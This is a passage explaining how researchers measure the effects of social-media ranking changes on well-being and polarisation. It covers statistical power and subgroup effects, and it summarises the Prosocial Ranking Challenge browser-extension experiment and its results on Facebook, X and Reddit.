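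A change can have a tiny average effect but a larger effect on a few people. Suppose it improves well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for a tenth of users, perhaps those with eating disorders who now see fewer diet videos, and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is 0.02, which takes 39,250 answers per group to detect. If the platform could identify the people affected and survey only them, it would need about 390 per group. This is a good reason to follow KGI's advice to include extra minors and extremely heavy users in holdout experiments.

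Narrower questions also help, because they can detect improvements that a question about life satisfaction would miss. When Instagram hid like counts in a test, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying that people reported less severe but no less common.

These null results don't prove that ranking has no effect on society. Publishers and politicians adapt their posts to what the ranking rewards, and everyone sees those posts, including the control group. An experiment that compares individual users cannot detect an effect that reaches both groups.

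### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Outside researchers can run long ranking experiments too. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. Several of the researchers also worked on KGI's report.

When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so every group had the same delay. Two-sevenths of participants were in the control group, and one-seventh were assigned to each of five algorithms. The researchers chose the first two algorithms in the table, and the other three won a competition.

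| Algorithm | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
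| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that suited the user, from 95 credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 |

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covers the 9,386 who completed a survey and kept it installed for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey. At least 30% of each participant's social media use had to be on a desktop computer, and 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

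The researchers had planned to combine all five algorithms in their main analysis. Compared with the control group:

- Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.
- Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, while time on X rose by 19 seconds.
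- Scores on Neely's four questions got worse by 0.038 standard deviations.
- Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change significantly.

A feed can therefore make people slightly less hostile to their opponents and, by their own account, give them a slightly worse experience. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes algorithms caused most of the decline in Neely scores. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be unpleasant, and that users may have lost posts they valued because these algorithms replaced political posts with ones from accounts they did not follow. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had not really tested the algorithms on users beforehand.

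Comparing the answers to each of Neely's questions separately would help to choose between these explanations. If more people said they had seen something "bad for the world", they may just have read more news. If fewer people reported a meaningful connection, the new feeds had probably displaced something they cared about.

With 3,739 final answers, a simple comparison of the groups could reliably detect only effects of about 0.10 standard deviations or larger. The researchers gained precision by comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones. If scores before and after correlate at 0.9, this cuts the necessary sample to about a fifth.

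Even so, the evidence on polarisation is not strong. The combined result only just passed the usual test of significance, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If none had changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false positive. But all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar narrowing of 2.1 points. The evidence for the decline in Neely scores is statistically stronger.

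Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough to capture lasting effects, because users tend to adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. Facebook's integrity holdout is a reason for caution, since its effect on activity may have taken much longer to reverse. The experiment may also have understated what a platform could achieve, because the extension did not work in phone apps and gave creators no reason to change what they posted.

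Some members of the team are now building similar feeds that Bluesky users can choose for themselves. Participants in the experiment didn't know which algorithm they had, but on Bluesky, researchers could see whether people who know what a feed is designed to do still want it a year later.
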